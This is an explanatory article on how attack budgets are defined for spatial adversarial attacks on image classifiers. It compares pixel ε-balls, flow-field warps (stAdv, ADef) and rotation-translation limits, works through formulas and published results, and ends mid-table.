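# Explicit budgets for spatial adversarial attacks

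## What is an attack budget, and why do moved pixels need their own?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "ship" or "horse". An adversarial attack makes a classifier fail by changing the picture slightly. Most research concerns pixel attacks, which add a small amount to the value of each pixel. Spatial attacks instead move the picture's content by rotating, shifting or warping it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gives two reasons for studying such failures. Classifiers are now used in systems where security matters, such as autonomous cars and face recognition, and a network that changes its answer when a person sees no difference has not robustly learned the underlying concept.

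An attack budget is the limit on how much an attacker can change. You need to know it to compare two attacks or two defences. Nearly everyone uses standard budgets for pixel attacks, but several spatial attacks have no stated limit.

### The allowed set and robust accuracy

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) defines an adversarial example for an image x and a classifier as a second image x′ that looks similar to x but that the classifier labels differently. A computer can immediately check whether the labels differ. Checking similarity is much harder, because an exact definition of "looks similar" would have to capture human perception.

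Researchers get around this by replacing similarity with an allowed set for each image, which contains every altered version that the attacker may submit. They try to choose the set so that all its members have the same correct label. The budget is the number that determines the set's size.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public ranking of robust classifiers, defines robust accuracy as the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. This measures the worst case, since a single change that fools the model makes the image count as a failure. Computing robust accuracy exactly is generally infeasible. For the sets of permitted changes that pixel attacks use, the problem is NP-hard (no known method solves all cases in reasonable time) even for a network with a single layer. Researchers instead run an attack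 and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. This count is an upper estimate because the attack may miss a change that would fool the model. Counting only images that have a certificate, which is a proof that no permitted change alters the answer, gives a lower estimate that is often far below the true value.

### The pixel ε-ball

A digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. Let δ be the list of all the changes that an attacker makes to these values. Two norms, or measures of total size, are in common use:

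$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and it adds up the changes across the whole picture. The ε-ball around an image x contains every point within distance ε_x of it under the chosen norm:

$$B(x, \varepsilon_x) = \{\, z : \|z - x\| \le \varepsilon_x \,\}$$

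The allowed set of a pixel attack consists of the valid images in this ball, those with every pixel value from 0 to 1.

With the ℓ∞ norm and the usual ε_x = 8/255, the attacker may raise or lower every colour value at once by up to 8 of the 255 levels, about 3% of the range. The changes a budget allows depend on the norm as well as the number. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values per image. Changing all of them by 8 levels gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, far above the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. But that ℓ2 budget would let an attacker change a single value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids.

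The standard way to search the ball is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues established as the reference attack. It has three steps:

1. Start at a random point inside the ball.
2. For each colour value, work out whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's loss (a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is), and move the value a small distance α in that direction.
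3. Move any value that has left the budget back to the nearest permitted one, then return to step 2.

In symbols, with S for the allowed set, Π for the move back into it, y for the correct label and θ for the model's parameters, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S}\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y; \theta))\big)$$

Adversarial training runs such an attack as the network learns and trains it on the altered images, so that it answers correctly even on the worst ones the attack can find.

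Mądry and colleagues' 2017 results show why an attack gives only an upper estimate of a network's accuracy under the worst perturbation in the budget. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. With a budget of ε_x = 8/255, a one-step attack lowered its accuracy to 56.1%, and better searches within the same budget lowered it further, to 50.0% with seven steps of PGD and 45.8% with twenty.

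### Why one fixed ε_x makes results comparable

A larger ball contains every smaller ball with the same centre, so raising ε_x gives the attacker new options without removing any. A model's true robust accuracy can therefore only fall or stay level. If one model scores 60% at 4/255 and another scores 50% at 8/255, we can't tell which is more robust, because the first might drop to 30% at 8/255. For this reason, in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) advise researchers to hold ε fixed across studies. They consider the exact value less important because people mostly cannot see changes below some threshold.

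The maintainers of the RobustBench ranking apply the rule strictly. An early copy of their web page, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, with entries up to November 2020, has a note beside every model whose developers had used 0.031 instead of 8/255. The two differ by about a tenth of one colour level. (The rounding survives: *Auto-ART* (2026), a paper on automated robustness testing, still gives its setting as 0.031 and labels it 8/255.)

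The standard budgets have not changed since Croce and colleagues set them. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) catalogued all 186 adversarially trained models in RobustBench's four tracks. ImageNet, in the last row, is a much larger collection of photographs.

| Images | Norm | Budget ε_x | Models | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 98 | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.5 | 20 | 76.36% |
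| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 38 | 32.12% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 30 | 46.69% |

Progress over time can be measured because the budget stayed the same. The best CIFAR-10 model on the 2020 page had a robust accuracy of 65.87% at 8/255, and the best in Bunzel's catalogue reaches 75.28% at the same budget. The first two rows of the table use the same photographs but cannot be compared this way, because they differ in both budget and models.

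A fair ranking requires both a shared budget and a strong enough attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for further RobustBench models on 1,000 ImageNet pictures at 4/255, under both 100-step PGD and AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks that RobustBench uses as its standard test. Under PGD, a wide residual network from 2024 scores 48.4% and a small transformer-type network from 2022 scores 46.0%. Under AutoAttack the order reverses, and the wide network scores 42.4% to the transformer's 43.1%. The wide network's six-point drop is not small, but the gap between the two models under AutoAttack is only seven pictures and may be noise.

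Wide use does not make 8/255 a realistic limit. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the setting is too strong to represent practical threats, and reports experiments in which even simple detectors caught nearly all the images that AutoAttack had altered at this strength. This objection is to the budget's realism, and two models tested at 8/255 still face the same limit.

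All four tracks limit how much colour values can change, but none limits how far pixels can move. Croce and colleagues mention spatial changes among several ways others were trying to bring the set of allowed changes closer to human perception.

### Describing movement with a flow field

A flow field, written ω, describes the movement that a budget must limit. It gives each pixel of the new picture an arrow pointing to the place in the original picture from which that pixel takes its value. If the new pixel i lies at (u_i, v_i) and its arrow is (Δu_i, Δv_i), the pixel copies the original's value at (u_i + Δu_i, v_i + Δv_i).

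The arrows run backwards, from the new picture to the old, so that every new pixel receives exactly one value. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that sending each old pixel forward to a new place would leave holes wherever no pixel landed.

An arrow will rarely end exactly on a pixel. Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, dealt with this by bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of nearby pixels, in a module they built so that networks could straighten or crop their own inputs. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, use the same rule for stAdv, an attack that warps images with a flow field. If the arrow ends at (u, v), and N is the set of the four pixels surrounding that point, the new value is

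$$\tilde{x}_i = \sum_{q \in N} x_q \,(1 - |u - u_q|)\,(1 - |v - v_q|)$$

where x_q is the value of neighbour q and (u_q, v_q) its position. Take an arrow that ends at (10.3, 5.6). The pixel at (10, 5) gets weight 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, the one at (11, 5) gets 0.12, the one at (10, 6) gets 0.42 and the one at (11, 6) gets 0.18. The weights add up to 1, so the result always lies between the darkest and the brightest of the four neighbours. A warp can therefore move and blend the values in the original picture, but it cannot make a pixel brighter than the brightest one already there. It could not put a white dot into an entirely black picture, for instance, which a pixel attack with a large enough budget could do.

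Interpolation also makes gradient-based attacks possible. When an arrow's end moves slightly, the new pixel value changes gradually, and Jaderberg and colleagues derive the slope of that change. An attacker can use the slope to calculate how each arrow affects the model's loss and adjust the arrows accordingly, much as PGD adjusts colour values.

Rotation and translation (a plain shift) are flow fields in which a few numbers determine all the arrows. Engstrom and colleagues describe them in the forward direction: rotate a pixel at position p around the centre of the image by an angle θ, then shift it by d = (δu, δv). To get the backward arrows one undoes the shift and then the rotation. Writing R for the rotation matrix, the arrow at position p in the new picture is

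$$\omega(p) = R_{-\theta}\,(p - d) - p$$

Without rotation this reduces to −d, so the arrow is the same at every pixel. The sign is negative because, when a picture shifts to the right, each new pixel takes its value from a point to its left. With rotation alone, the arrow at the centre has length zero, and the lengths of the others are proportional to their distance from the centre.

A combined rotation and shift has three adjustable numbers, while a free warp of a CIFAR-10 image has 2,048, two for each of its 1,024 pixels. Code for the first is easy to adapt to the second. *Spatio-temporal video autoencoder with differentiable memory* (2015) describes a system for predicting the next frame of a video that uses a modified version of Jaderberg and colleagues' module. The original module applies a single transformation to the whole image, and the modified version accepts a separate translation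 for each pixel.

### A shift of one pixel

When a row of eight pixels, four black followed by four white, is shifted one pixel to the right, each pixel takes the value of its left neighbour. The first pixel has no left neighbour, so it keeps its original value.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 255 | 255 | 255 | 255 |
| Shifted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 255 | 255 | 255 |
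| Change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −255 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The picture still shows a black area next to a white one, and hardly anyone would notice the difference in a full-sized photograph. Yet the pixel at the edge has changed by 255/255, the largest change possible, so the ℓ∞ distance is about 32 times the usual budget. In a CIFAR-sized image made of 32 such rows, the shift also produces an ℓ2 distance of about 9.8, almost twenty times the standard budget of 0.5.

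The pixel budget permits very little movement. If the row moves by a fraction s of a pixel, interpolation gives pixel 5 the value 255 × (1 − s), a change of 255 × s levels. To stay within 8/255, the row may move by no more than 8/255 of a pixel, roughly 0.03. The ℓ∞ distance also fails to distinguish larger shifts. It is 255/255 whether the row moves by one, two or three pixels, and turning the row into its photographic negative gives the same value. A picture of a uniformly grey wall can move any distance and the ℓ∞ distance will still be zero. The pixel norm depends on the contrast at the edges of objects, which has little to do with how far they have moved.

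Xiao and colleagues used the one-pixel shift to explain why they gave up pixel distances when they designed their attack, and Mucsányi and colleagues call it a blind spot of the ε-ball. Engstrom and colleagues point out that closeness in a pixel norm is sufficient for two images to look alike, but not necessary. This matters for defences because they also found that robustness to pixel attacks does not imply robustness to rotations and shifts.

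Enlarging the ball to cover small movements fails, for a reason Mądry and colleagues give in a remark about an earlier study with a very large budget. On a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change each value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then tell what the picture showed. Covering the one-pixel shift would take ε_x = 1, and a ball of that radius contains every possible image.

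The limit therefore has to apply to the movement itself. We can limit a shift to a number of pixels and a rotation to an angle. For free warps, *Joint Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) proposes a displacement budget, ε_ω, which caps the length of the longest arrow in the flow field. In the example above, that length is one pixel, whether the edge runs between black and white or between two shades of grey.

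## What goes wrong when an attack's strength is only implicit?

stAdv, the warping attack of Xiao and colleagues, has no displacement budget. It minimises a sum of two terms, one for fooling the network and one for the roughness of the warp, and the size of the movement is whatever results. Its strength is therefore implicit: nobody chooses it, and it depends on the weight of the penalty, the image and the network.

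### How stAdv weighs movement against success

stAdv is a targeted attack, meaning that the attacker picks a wrong class t and looks for a flow field ω that makes the network answer t. The field it looks for minimises

$$L_{adv}(x, \omega) + \tau\, L_{flow}(\omega)$$

The adversarial loss L_adv measures how far the network is from answering t. If Z_k is the score that the network gives class k on the warped image,

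$$L_{adv} = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i - Z_t,\; 0\Big)$$

This is the amount by which the highest score among the other classes exceeds the score of t. It is zero once t scores at least as high, so moving pixels further gains nothing.

The flow loss compares each pixel p with its neighbours N(p) and adds up the differences between their arrows:

$$L_{flow}(\omega) = \sum_{p} \sum_{q \in N(p)} \sqrt{(\Delta u_p - \Delta u_q)^2 + (\Delta v_p - \Delta v_q)^2}$$

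Neighbouring pixels that move nearly the same distance in nearly the same direction add little to the sum. Xiao and colleagues chose this sum to keep warps smooth, so that the altered pictures would look natural.

The parameter τ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Xiao and colleagues used τ = 0.05 in all their main experiments and minimised the sum with L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates the function's curvature from the gradients of earlier steps.

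### Success rates without a size

stAdv reached its target on 99.56% of attempts against a small CIFAR-10 network (a ResNet-32 with 0.47 million parameters) and 98.84% against a wide ResNet-34 with 46 million. On three networks for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the rates ran from 99.95% to 100%.

These results show that smooth warps fool ordinary networks almost every time. Success rates this close to 100% differ too little to show much about which network is harder to fool. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, notes that any attack without a size limit should eventually succeed on every image, if only by turning it into a real example of another class. A lower rate usually means that someone has applied the attack incorrectly.

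Xiao and colleagues also tested adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, where the rates are lower and more varied. They compared stAdv with two pixel attacks: FGSM, which takes a single step, and C&W, which searches by optimisation. Each network had been trained on images altered by FGSM, by PGD, or by attacks on other networks ("ensemble"). The table gives the success rate of each attack.

| Network | Training | FGSM | C&W | stAdv |
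|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | FGSM | 13.10% | 11.9% | 43.36% |
| ResNet-32 | Ensemble | 10.00% | 10.3% | 36.89% |
| ResNet-32 | PGD | 22.8% | 21.4% | 49.19% |
| Wide ResNet-34 | FGSM | 5.04% | 7.61% | 31.66% |
| Wide ResNet-34 | Ensemble | 4.65% | 8.43% | 29.56% |
| Wide ResNet-34 | PGD | 14.9% | 13.90% | 31.6% |

The last column does not show that ensemble training protects best against warps, because it does not report displacement. The 36.89% and the 49.19% may come from warps of quite different sizes. We also cannot compare figures across a row, because the pixel attacks had a limit of 8 colour levels and stAdv had no limit.

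It is also unclear whether the examples in the table were made against the defended networks. Xiao and colleagues write that they tested examples "generated against" the two networks, which could mean the undefended versions. The FGSM column also suggests this. Its 14.9% for the PGD-trained wide network is close to the 12.7% of unaltered images that Mądry and colleagues' network got wrong, and far below that network's 43.9% error under a direct one-step attack. This is not proof, because targeted attacks also succeed less often. If the examples did come from undefended networks, the stAdv column shows how well a warp made for one network transfers to another.

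In another test in the same paper, Xiao and colleagues put a blur in front of the CIFAR-10 networks, replacing each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it. On stAdv images made without accounting for the blur, the two networks recovered to 45.12% and 50.12% accuracy. When they treated the blur as part of the network and ran stAdv again, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

### The same τ allows different sizes

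Running stAdv directly on every defended network with the same τ would still not make the results comparable. Suppose a warp has a flow loss of 40 when its longest arrow is one pixel. The flow loss grows in proportion to the arrows, so with τ = 0.05 each additional pixel in the longest arrow adds 2 points to the penalty. Suppose also that three networks each score the right class 6 points above the target, and that this lead shrinks at a steady rate as the warp grows.

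| Network | Points gained per pixel | Points paid per pixel | Movement needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 2 | 0.5 pixels | succeeds at 0.5 pixels |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2 pixels | succeeds at 2 pixels |
| C | 1.5 | 2 | 4 pixels | picture does not move, attack fails |

The success rate counts A and B equally, although fooling B took four times as much movement. The attack fails on C because the penalty for each pixel of movement is larger than the gain. So τ sets the minimum gain required per pixel of movement, but doesn't limit the total movement.

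The rate of return also depends on something that has nothing to do with robustness. Doubling all of C's scores leaves every answer it gives unchanged, because the highest score is still the highest. But the warp now gains 3 points per pixel, which is more than it costs, and stAdv moves the picture by 4 pixels and succeeds. Multiplying a network's scores by any positive number c has the same effect as dividing τ by c:

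$$c\,L_{adv} + \tau L_{flow} = c\left(L_{adv} + \frac{\tau}{c} L_{flow}\right)$$

A developer could make a network look robust to stAdv at τ = 0.05 by dividing its scores by a large number, but this would not change the set of warps that a displacement budget allows.

### Why the flow loss is not a measure of size

Flow loss does not behave like the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms of pixel attacks, which is a problem for the obvious fix of ignoring τ and reporting the flow loss of each successful warp. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) lists flow loss as stAdv's distance metric in a table of attacks, in the same column as those norms.

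A translation of any length has a flow loss of zero, even one that shifts a whole CIFAR-10 image by ten pixels, almost a third of its width. When a picture shifts as a whole, every arrow equals the same vector d, so every term of the sum is the length of d − d, which is zero. For the same reason, adding d to all the arrows of any other warp leaves its flow loss unchanged. But moving only one pixel in the middle of the picture by a distance of one gives a flow loss of 8 if each pixel has four neighbours, because the sum contains four differences of length 1 from that pixel to its neighbours and four more in the opposite direction.

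It is reasonable for a penalty on visible distortion not to count shifts, since shifting a picture does not distort it. This is a defect only when someone reads the penalty's value as the size of the perturbation.

The flow loss also depends on image resolution. Let φ describe a smooth warp of a square picture, with positions and arrows both given as shares of the width. In an image W pixels wide, the arrow at pixel p is

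$$\omega(p) = W\,\varphi(p/W)$$

Neighbouring pixels are 1/W apart on the scale that φ uses, so φ differs between them by approximately its slope divided by W. Converting back to pixels multiplies this difference by W, which cancels the division, so the difference between neighbouring arrows is about the same at every resolution. But the number of neighbouring pairs grows with W², so doubling the width and height makes the flow loss about four times as large.

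A horizontal stretch is a simple check. If the arrow at column x has length 0.1x, horizontal neighbours differ by 0.1 and vertical neighbours do not differ. There are W(W − 1) horizontal pairs, and the sum counts each one twice.

| Image width | Longest arrow | Flow loss | Penalty at τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 3.1 pixels | 198.4 | 9.9 |
| 64 pixels | 6.3 pixels | 806.4 | 40.3 |
| 299 pixels | 29.8 pixels | 17,820.4 | 891.0 |

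The stretch looks the same in all three images, and its longest arrow is always about a tenth of the width. Yet its penalty at 299 pixels, a common size for photographs, is about ninety times the penalty at CIFAR-10 size. (Measuring the arrows as shares of the width reduces the growth but does not remove it: the flow loss then doubles when the width doubles.)

### Can we measure the size afterwards?

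Zhang and Wang (2019) wrote that stAdv's penalty has no direct connection to a quantifiable measure of attack strength, which researchers need to evaluate robustness and compare algorithms. They limited displacement in advance instead. Penalties remain in use, though. In *ARMOR*, Lee, Korgialas and colleagues (2026) run the flow attack with a smoothness weight instead of a displacement budget, although they clip the resulting pixel changes.

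An attack without a limit still produces a particular flow field for each image, so researchers can measure the size of the displacements after the attack has finished. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends that, for unbounded attacks in general, researchers report the distortion the attack needed, as a curve, mean or median, instead of the success rate. They may also state a threshold and count the attack as having failed on any image where the change exceeds it.

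Xiao and colleagues did report sizes in an appendix, where they tried values of τ from 0.0005 to 0.05 to find the smallest deformation that still fooled the network. They calculated the root-mean-square arrow length. This measure registers a shift of the whole picture, and it does not grow with the number of pixels because it averages over them. The results were 0.0518 ± 0.0566 on MNIST and 0.00276 ± 0.00231 on CIFAR-10. The spread is larger than the mean on MNIST and nearly as large on CIFAR-10, so the amount of movement must have varied greatly between images.

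But these figures can't be converted into displacement budgets, because the table gives no unit and an average doesn't determine how long the longest arrow is. In an image of 1,024 pixels, the longest arrow can be anywhere from 1 times the root-mean-square length, if all the pixels move equally far, to 32 times, if only one moves.

Measuring an attack's strength afterwards also works only if the attack was designed to keep the measured quantity small. stAdv penalizes differences between arrows rather than their lengths. If it fools a network with arrows two pixels long, a rougher warp with half-pixel arrows might have fooled it too, but stAdv's objective doesn't favor shorter arrows.

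### ADef, an attack that looks for small displacements

Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), in *ADef*, built a warping attack that does report the relevant quantity. They define the size of a flow field as the length of its longest arrow, in pixels:

$$\|\omega\|_T = \max_p \|\omega(p)\|_2$$

A displacement budget limits this length. Alaifari and colleagues note that the length is not strictly a distance between two pictures, because flow fields of different sizes can produce the same picture, as with the uniformly grey wall.

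ADef adapts DeepFool, a pixel attack that repeatedly treats the network as if it were linear. Let l be the correct class. Each round has five steps:

1. For each wrong class k under consideration, calculate the gap f = Z_k − Z_l, which is negative as long as l is ahead of k.
2. Calculate D_p, the direction and rate at which changing the arrow at pixel p would raise f.
3. Assuming that these rates stay constant, find the flow field with the smallest sum of squared arrow lengths that raises f to zero.
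4. Smooth this field with a Gaussian filter, which averages each arrow with those around it, and rescale the result so that it still closes the gap.
5. Choose the class whose field has the shortest longest arrow, and warp the picture with it. If the network still answers correctly, start again from the warped picture.

Without the smoothing, the field in step 3 is

$$\omega = -\frac{f(x)}{\sum_p \|D_p\|^2}\, D$$

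The rate D_p is the network's sensitivity to the pixel's value multiplied by the picture's contrast at that point. The arrows are therefore longest along edges and have zero length in areas of even colour. The rates change as the picture warps, so one round is rarely enough. ADef needed between four and seven rounds on average.

Alaifari and colleagues counted an ADef attack as successful if the network misclassified the deformed image and the longest vector in the total displacement field was at most 3 pixels. They calculated the success rate over the images that the network had originally classified correctly, and averaged the displacement over the successful attacks. The last column of the table gives this average as a share of image width.

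| Network | Image width | Success rate | Average longest arrow | Share of width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-A | 28 pixels | 99.85% | 1.195 pixels | 4.3% |
| MNIST-B | 28 pixels | 99.51% | 1.084 pixels | 3.9% |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 299 pixels | 98.94% | 0.598 pixels | 0.20% |
| ResNet-101 (ImageNet) | 224 pixels | 99.78% | 0.556 pixels | 0.25% |

The success rates are again nearly identical, but the displacements differ. The digit networks withstand about twice as much movement as the photograph networks in pixels, and around twenty times as much as a share of image width. The choice of unit can even reverse a ranking, as Inception-v3 needed slightly more movement than ResNet-101 in pixels but slightly less as a share of width. The 3-pixel threshold has the same problem, since it is over a tenth of the width of a digit image but about one hundredth of the width of an Inception-v3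 photograph.

Success rates are more informative when many images need a larger deformation than the threshold allows. ADef's success rate fell to 6.67% on MNIST-A and 20.35% on MNIST-B after the networks were adversarially trained with PGD. When they were trained on ADef's deformations instead, its success rate was higher, at 54.16% and 45.07%. This was surprising, and Alaifari and colleagues wanted to see it tested on ImageNet before drawing firm conclusions.

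One of Xiao and colleagues' MNIST networks has the same architecture as MNIST-B, and stAdv's success rate on its PGD-trained version was 28.13%, compared with 20.35% for ADef. We can't conclude from these rates that stAdv is the stronger attack, because ADef's rate excludes warps above 3 pixels, while stAdv's includes warps of any size. stAdv also had to make the network predict a particular wrong class, whereas ADef could succeed with any wrong class.

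### From smallest displacements to an accuracy curve

ADef and PGD approach the problem from opposite ends. PGD is a fixed-budget attack, which looks for the most damaging change within a given limit. ADef is a minimum-size search, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. For flow fields the two problems are

$$\max_{\|\omega\|_T \le \varepsilon_\omega} L(x, \omega) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\omega}\ \|\omega\|_T \ \text{ such that the network answers wrongly}$$

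*AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of pixel attacks, describes searching for the smallest successful change as more complex than attacking within a fixed budget, because the attack has to both succeed and minimize the change. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) explains that a single run of such a search gives the accuracy at every budget. It also notes that attacks which use a penalty to trade success against size can find the smallest change only if the penalty's weight is tuned separately for each image. stAdv with a single weight τ for all images therefore neither finds the smallest change for each image nor keeps the changes within a fixed budget.

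To get the accuracy curve, let d(x) be the smallest displacement found for image x, with d(x) = 0 if the network is already wrong without an attack. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use the following formula for pixel attacks, and it applies to displacements without change:

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{\text{number of test images with } d(x) > \varepsilon}{\text{number of test images}}$$

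Suppose the true smallest displacements that cause misclassification for ten images are 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.6, 2.4 and 4.0 pixels. Nine are above zero, so the accuracy without an attack is 90%. Seven are above 0.3, so the robust accuracy at a budget of 0.3 pixels is 70%. The same list gives the accuracy at any other budget.

A real search may miss the smallest warp. Suppose it finds a warp of 0.9 pixels instead of 0.2 for the second image, and 0.7 instead of 0.3 for the third, but finds the smallest warp for the rest.

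| Budget ε_ω | True robust accuracy | Accuracy from the search |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 pixels | 70% | 90% |
| 0.5 pixels | 50% | 70% |
| 1 pixel | 40% | 40% |
| 3 pixels | 10% | 10% |

As with any attack, the result is an upper estimate, so the calculated curve is never below the true one. The error may also not show at a large threshold. In this example, a researcher who checked only at 3 pixels would see nothing wrong, even though the figure at 0.3 pixels is 20 points too high. For pixel attacks, Scionis and colleagues reduce the error by running several different searches and keeping the smallest change found for each image.

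ADef can miss smaller warps for three reasons. It inherits its method from DeepFool, which, as Huang and colleagues point out, is not guaranteed to find the smallest change. On ImageNet, ADef considered only the class that the network ranked second, though another class might have been easier to reach. Step 3 also minimises the sum of squared lengths, while the reported size is the length of the longest arrow. For example, suppose the gap is 5 points, and moving two pixels closes it by 3 and 4 points per pixel of distance. The formula gives arrows of 0.6 and 0.8, so the reported size is 0.8, but moving both pixels by about 0.71 would also close the gap.

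Smoothing has a larger effect. Alaifari and colleagues repeated the Inception-v3 experiment with Gaussian filters of different widths, keeping the threshold at 3 pixels.

| Filter width (standard deviation) | Success rate | Average longest arrow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no smoothing) | 99.12% | 0.527 pixels |
| 1 | 98.94% | 0.598 pixels |
| 2 | 95.91% | 0.769 pixels |
| 4 | 86.66% | 0.963 pixels |
| 8 | 67.54% | 1.168 pixels |

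On the same network and at the same threshold, 32% of the images appear to resist every warp of up to 3 pixels with the widest filter, but fewer than 1% do without smoothing. The averages understate this difference because they leave out the images on which ADef needed more than 3 pixels. If the allowed set contains every flow field with arrows of up to 3 pixels, the 32% greatly overestimates robustness. It could be a fair estimate for an attacker limited to very smooth warps, but then the limit on smoothness must be stated too.

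## How is a budget set for rotation and translation?

A rotation and shift together have only three adjustable numbers, so the simplest budget limits each one separately. Engstrom and colleagues published such a budget in 2017, and later researchers have reused it, enlarged it or adapted its limits to a particular task.

### Three limits that form a box

The three numbers are the angle θ, the horizontal shift δu and the vertical shift δv. With the centre of the picture at (0, 0), turning first and shifting second moves the pixel at (u, v) to (u′, v′), where

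$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v$$

On CIFAR-10 the attacker may use any combination that satisfies

$$|\theta| \le 30^\circ, \qquad |\delta u| \le 3, \qquad |\delta v| \le 3$$

These combinations fill a rectangular box centred on the unaltered picture. Engstrom and colleagues kept the box small so that the altered pictures would still look like the originals.

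They describe the shift limit as roughly 10% of the image size. Three pixels are 10.7% of the width of an MNIST image (28 pixels) and 9.4% of the width of a CIFAR-10 image (32 pixels). For ImageNet, they give a limit of 24 pixels and an image size of 299 × 299, which makes the limit only 8.0%. The 299 may be a slip, since 24 pixels are 10.7% of a 224-pixel image, the more common input size for the ResNet-50 network they tested. Anyone who repeated the test using "10% of 299 pixels" would allow shifts of 30 pixels, a quarter more than 24. A usable budget therefore needs to state both the limit in pixels and the image size.

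One number could not replace the three limits, because degrees and pixels have no common unit. Separate limits also let researchers test each movement alone. The table gives the 2017 accuracies of ordinarily trained networks when the attacker tries a grid of values across the box. (A grid search found far more failures than gradient steps did.)

| Images | Unaltered | Shifts only | Rotations only | Both |
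|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.31% | 89.80% | 70.98% | 26.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.62% | 66.17% | 24.71% | 2.80% |
| ImageNet | 75.96% | 60.42% | 44.98% | 31.42% |

Rotations lowered accuracy more than translations on all three datasets at these limits, but a budget of ±5° and 10 pixels might reverse the result.

In the MNIST row, shifts alone fooled the network on 9.5% of the digits and rotations alone on 28.3%. An attacker who had to choose one or the other for each digit could therefore fool it on at most 37.8%, leaving an accuracy of at least 61.5%. When the attacker can combine them, accuracy falls to 26.02%. The network therefore classifies more than a third of the digits correctly under every shift alone and every rotation alone in the grid, but misclassifies them under some combination of the two.

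A box permits these combinations even when every number is at its maximum. The longest permitted shift on CIFAR-10 is thus 4.2 pixels, along the diagonal. A budget could keep the same three maximum values and still exclude the extreme combinations, for example by requiring

$$\frac{|\theta|}{30^\circ} + \frac{|\delta u|}{3} + \frac{|\delta v|}{3} \le 1$$

This set takes up only a sixth of the box.

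### Adding scale and shear

Barbany Mayor (2020), in *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, keeps the limits of 30° for rotation and 3 pixels for translation. The paper also allows a shear of up to 20° either way, which slants the picture, and separate horizontal and vertical scale factors between 0.6 and 1.4. Each limit is set by hand, independently of the others, with the aim of keeping the picture recognisable to people at the extremes.

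On ordinary MNIST networks, accuracy under the worst of ten random transformations was 27.19% in the three-number box and 0.16% in the six-number box. A grid search of the smaller box had already reduced accuracy to zero, so the true robust accuracy could not fall further. The random-search results differ because damaging transformations are more common in the larger box, where ten random tries almost always include one.

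Two boxes with identical limits can contain different pictures if the shift and rotation are applied in a different order. Barbany Mayor shifts the picture and then rotates it, the reverse of the order in the formula above. A shift of 3 pixels in both directions followed by a 30° turn has the same effect as a 30° turn followed by a shift of 1.1 pixels in one direction and 4.1 in the other. The 4.1-pixel shift exceeds the limit set by Engstrom and colleagues.

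The photograph's starting position matters too. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) uses the box of ±30° and 3 pixels but distinguishes the range an attack searches from the set of pictures the researcher intends to cover. Suppose that set contains every view of a ship tilted by up to 15° from upright. A photograph already tilted 15° to the right must be turned 30° to the left to reach the other end of the set, so the search must cover ±30°. But the search then also includes turning that photograph 30° to the right, which tilts the ship by 45° and takes it outside the intended set. Accuracy over the searched range can therefore be lower than over the intended set.

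### Converting an angle into a displacement

To compare a rotation limit with a displacement budget, one needs the distance that a pixel travels. A pixel at distance r from the centre moves along a circle. Its old position, its new position and the centre form a triangle with two sides of length r and an angle θ between them. Cutting this triangle in half gives two right-angled triangles, each with a short side of r·sin(θ/2), so the displacement is

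$$2r \sin(\theta/2)$$

Rotating a picture about its centre moves the corners furthest. In a square picture W pixels wide, the middle of a corner pixel is (W − 1)/√2 pixels from the centre, or 21.9 pixels when W is 32.

| Rotation | Corner displacement, 32-pixel image | Corner displacement, 299-pixel image |
|---|---|---|
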